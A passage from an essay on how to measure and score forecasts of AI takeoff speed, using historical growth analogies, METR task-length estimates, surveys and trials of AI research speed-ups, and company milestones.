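The list of industries would have caused the most trouble. Judging by Crafts's growth rates, a rough substitute for technical progress, cotton grew 5.5 times as fast between 1760 and 1800 as between 1700 and 1760, iron 6.8 times, leather 2.3 times and linen only 1.2 times. A sensible list drawn up in 1760 might have left out cotton, which was still a small industry. A modern list therefore needs a rule for adding fields, for example whenever a new one reaches a stated share of sales.

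An observer could not have told from any of the early signs whether the progress would last, or that leading counties such as Norfolk would fall behind.

Revisions to the data would have affected the output clock most. Christiano expected his four-to-one ratio to apply on other timescales, so under a rough version of his rule, a change is fast if the doubling time falls by more than a factor of four. Before 1800, English productivity doubled about every 350 years, on the preferred estimate of Bouscasse and colleagues. On the older figures, the doubling time from 1801 to 1830 was 54 years, which makes the change fast. On Crafts's figures, it was about 370 years, which means there was no acceleration.

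Bouscasse and colleagues' own models also give different results. In their simple model, the doubling time falls from about 177 years to 40 after 1810, a ratio of 4.4, which is fast. In their preferred model, which uses the same data, the ratio is about 2.5, which is slow. A forecaster who uses productivity to measure the speed of an AI takeoff should therefore name the model as well as the data.

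Archaeologists have tried to use the scars on ancient cereal ears to estimate how fast domestication happened. Under the strongest selection that Allaby and colleagues found in barley, the non-shattering share rises by less than 4 percentage points in 30 years even at its fastest, too slowly for any farmer to have noticed. At the rate Hillman and Davies measured in their harvesting experiments, the whole change would have happened within a working life.

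A start marker can also be set too low. About 10 per cent of the scars on wild barley look domesticated, so an archaeologist who used 10 per cent as the marker could date the start of domestication to a time when all the barley was still wild. Surveys of the share of work done by AI would have a similar problem if they counted every task in which somebody opened a chatbot, so the surveyors would need to measure the false positives before anyone relied on the 10 per cent marker.

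### Task length in tests and at work

The capability clock depends on a scale that statisticians have only recently begun to check. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the length of task that each of 26 AIs can complete, using their results on 228 tasks and without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the time people need. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A clock that started at 3 minutes could show a burst of progress and then a slowdown because of the scale. Starting at 40 hours avoids that stretch, though nobody yet has enough week-long tasks to know whether difficulty rises steadily beyond it.

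ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested another assumption, that METR knows exactly how long each task takes a person. Some people failed the tasks, and METR had to estimate the time for tasks that nobody completed. Allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The task lengths were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

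This helps if takeoff speed is measured as the time between two task lengths. If METR's lengths were all 2.3 times too long, the true dates of both markers would be 1.2 doublings later, or about five months at the current pace, but the time between them would not change. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which would distort the doubling time.

Task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores are much longer than those AI agents manage in real work. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often agents succeed at tasks from the companies' own staff, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these figures with the extrapolations. For the best AI available on 1 September, the extrapolated length is 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success, compared with about 12 minutes in OpenAI's internal data and about 9 minutes in Google's.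 Part of that gap comes from comparing different models, but when Naam matched the models, the extrapolated lengths were still 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

The two kinds of evidence give start dates for the capability clock that are years apart. By the extrapolation, AI would have reached 40 hours around November 2026. Starting from 12 minutes, it still needs 7.6 doublings to reach 40 hours, which would take two and a half years at four months each. It could take longer, since Naam reports that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did.

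The success rate a milestone requires matters nearly as much as the kind of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports from OpenAI's data that agents finished 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without help. Combined with the 12-minute figure for 80 per cent success, this implies that agents can complete tasks of roughly two hours at 50 per cent success, about ten times as long. The same agents passed 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models, a difference that a single average would hide, as national averages hid the growth of the cotton industry.

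I'd use both tests with known answers and company records to date a milestone. The tests let an outsider compare models over several years, and the records show whether the ability is useful. A forecaster has to say which one will decide the claim.

Companies now release models more often, which can also make a graph of record scores look steeper. When Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up, it guarded against this by filling in values between releases. It also fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and judged each by how well it predicted scores up to six months later, so that a close fit to past data was not enough. Three of its four measures had accelerated. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, rose in a straight line.

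### How well anyone can measure the research speed-up

METR lists three ways to estimate the share of AI research that AI already does. Researchers can compare transcripts of real work with tasks of known length, run controlled trials, or ask staff. All three methods have had problems.

Randomised trials should give the most reliable evidence. In early 2025 METR randomly assigned open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower. When METR tried to repeat the trial with better tools, many developers would no longer take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR thinks this biased the new estimate downwards (METR 2026). It had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time people who ran several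 agents at once. The result, a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times according to the AI Futures Project, is best read as a lower bound.

Surveys give higher estimates. METR (2026) found that the typical respondent thought AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2 and their speed by a factor of 3. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that their output had increased by a factor of 4.

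Between the two sits an indirect method. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher some of whose colleagues disagree with the analysis, started from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merge each day. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, the simplest model of production gives

researcher speed-up = 8^0.5 = 2.83

The overall speed-up barely depends on how well code can substitute for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would have moved their time to other work, so to produce 8 times the code they must have coded about 23 times as fast. If it is a good substitute, they would have spent most of their day coding, and each hour need only have produced about 5 times as much. The overall speed-up is 2.75 in the first case and 2.91 in the second.

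The speed-up estimate depends far more on how valuable the code is. In the early trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they used AI. If AI inflates Anthropic's line count by a similar amount, the speed-up falls to about 2. People also use AI to write programs they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa settled on a speed-up of about 2.5.

| Method | Date | Estimated speed-up |
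|---|---|---|
| Controlled trial | Early 2025 | About 20% slower |
| The same developers' own belief | Early 2025 | About 20% faster |
| Second controlled trial, biased downwards | Early 2026 | 1.04 to 1.2 times |
| Survey of AI users, value of work | March 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Anthropic staff survey | March 2026 | 4 times |
| Inference from Anthropic's code | Second quarter of 2026 | About 2.5 times |
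| Inference from Anthropic's model progress, by Cotra | November 2026 | About 10 times |
| Anthropic staff, informally | November 2026 | About 12 times |

These rows cover different people, dates and tools, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Some of the rise is surely real. But converting a researcher's speed into the pace of AI progress adds more uncertainty. Kwa uses a formula in which progress rises with labour to the power 0.55, so a 2.83-fold speed-up makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes a 3.5-fold speed-up. In Cotra's fuller model, doubling it takes about a tenfold speed-up. A clock that starts when the pace of AI progress doubles should therefore measure how fast the models improve and use staff speed as supporting evidence.

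Measurements of AI models can change when they include models that companies have not released. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was about 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku model, and 1.9 once METR added more recent internal models. Outsiders who see only released models would date the start of a takeoff later. A constant release delay would not change the takeoff's measured length, since it shifts the start and end equally. But if companies held models back for two months at the start and eight months at the end, the public would measure the takeoff as six months longer than it was.

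Companies also decide how to word the result. According to Brinsa, the private version of Anthropic's August report gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. The public version said only that the factor was not yet 2. An assessor can avoid disputes over whether a result has reached the threshold by publishing the estimate and its range.

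### Milestones that companies and forecasters have already fixed

OpenAI has named a start and an end point for measuring a takeoff, perhaps without meaning to. In autumn 2025 it set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 18 months later. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

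Two months later, OpenAI's agents were finishing fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. The two statements are compatible because the definition allows human direction and sets no success rate, so an agent that occasionally finished a three-day task would qualify. OpenAI set a date in advance, which few companies have done, but it judged its own result against a standard that would have been hard to fail. The 2028 goal would be much more useful with a success rate, a set of tasks and an outside judge.

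Forecasters have turned some milestones into questions that an outsider can score. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has carried a question based on Christiano's rule, asking whether world output will double over four years before it doubles in one. Another Metaculus question asked when a "weakly general" AI would arrive, and one of its conditions was a conversation test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a contest that no longer runs. A question that may stay open for a decade should name a second data source in case the first disappears.

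A numerical forecast can also be tested. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI acceleration, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's central estimate counts against that forecast. A prediction of "modest gains" would have been too vague for the estimate to count against it.

Discovery and physical technology have fewer milestones. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. Records like these could test Clark's claim about the pace of science if somebody specified the fields and the size of the increase beforehand.

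Measuring the research clock requires information that companies control. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) covers how much its researchers use agents, what that costs relative to their pay, how they spend their time, how much code they change, how many experiments they run and how the company's models score on a capabilities index. Naam wants other companies, starting with Anthropic, to publish data of the same quality. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's blunter proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. METR's approach is a partial substitute, since it kept the right to disclose Anthropic's redactions and published a table describing what was missing.

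### Two claims that could be scored

"Takeoff will be fast" usually means that AI research will speed itself up within months. A version that could be scored is, "Within 12 months of first finding that a leading company's models improve twice as fast as they did before AI helped with the research, outside assessors will find them improving eight times as fast, and this will happen by the end of 2030." An estimate below four times at the 12-month mark would refute the claim. An estimate between four and eight times would be too close to call, given METR's error range, and the assessors would have to assess the models again.

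"Takeoff will be slow" needs two versions, because people use it for two different beliefs.

| Claim | Statement to score | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Research pace goes from 2 to 8 times within 12 months, by the end of 2030 | A pace below 4 times after 12 months, or no eightfold pace by the end of 2030 |
| Slow, meaning long | AI takes over 20 years to go from 10% to 90% of the fixed list of American work | AI reaches 90% in 20 years or less |
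| Slow, meaning visible early | American output grows by more than 10% in some year before the research pace reaches 8 times | The pace reaches 8 times while yearly growth has never passed 10% |

Christiano's rule for world output would also test the last belief, but only after output had doubled within a single year. The version in the table can fail sooner. Someone might still argue that an eightfold research pace is well short of the decisive point, but they should name a higher figure now.

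Moll and Imas's forecast is already nearly specific enough to test. A single year of growth above 10 per cent in a large advanced economy within the next 10 to 15 years would count heavily against it. Amodei's statement that AI could bring growth of 10 to 15 per cent is harder to test, because "could" is compatible with any outcome.

Attaching a probability solves that problem. A common method squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the claim comes true and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives the fast claim 80 per cent scores 0.04 if it comes true and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who says 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way. One result is weak evidence of who forecasts better, which is a reason to score all five clocks and ask for a forecast at each marker.

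The fast claim is the easiest to test soon. METR estimated Anthropic's pace in October 2026 at 1.9, so another assessment could start the research clock within months, and the 12-month reading would come a year after that.
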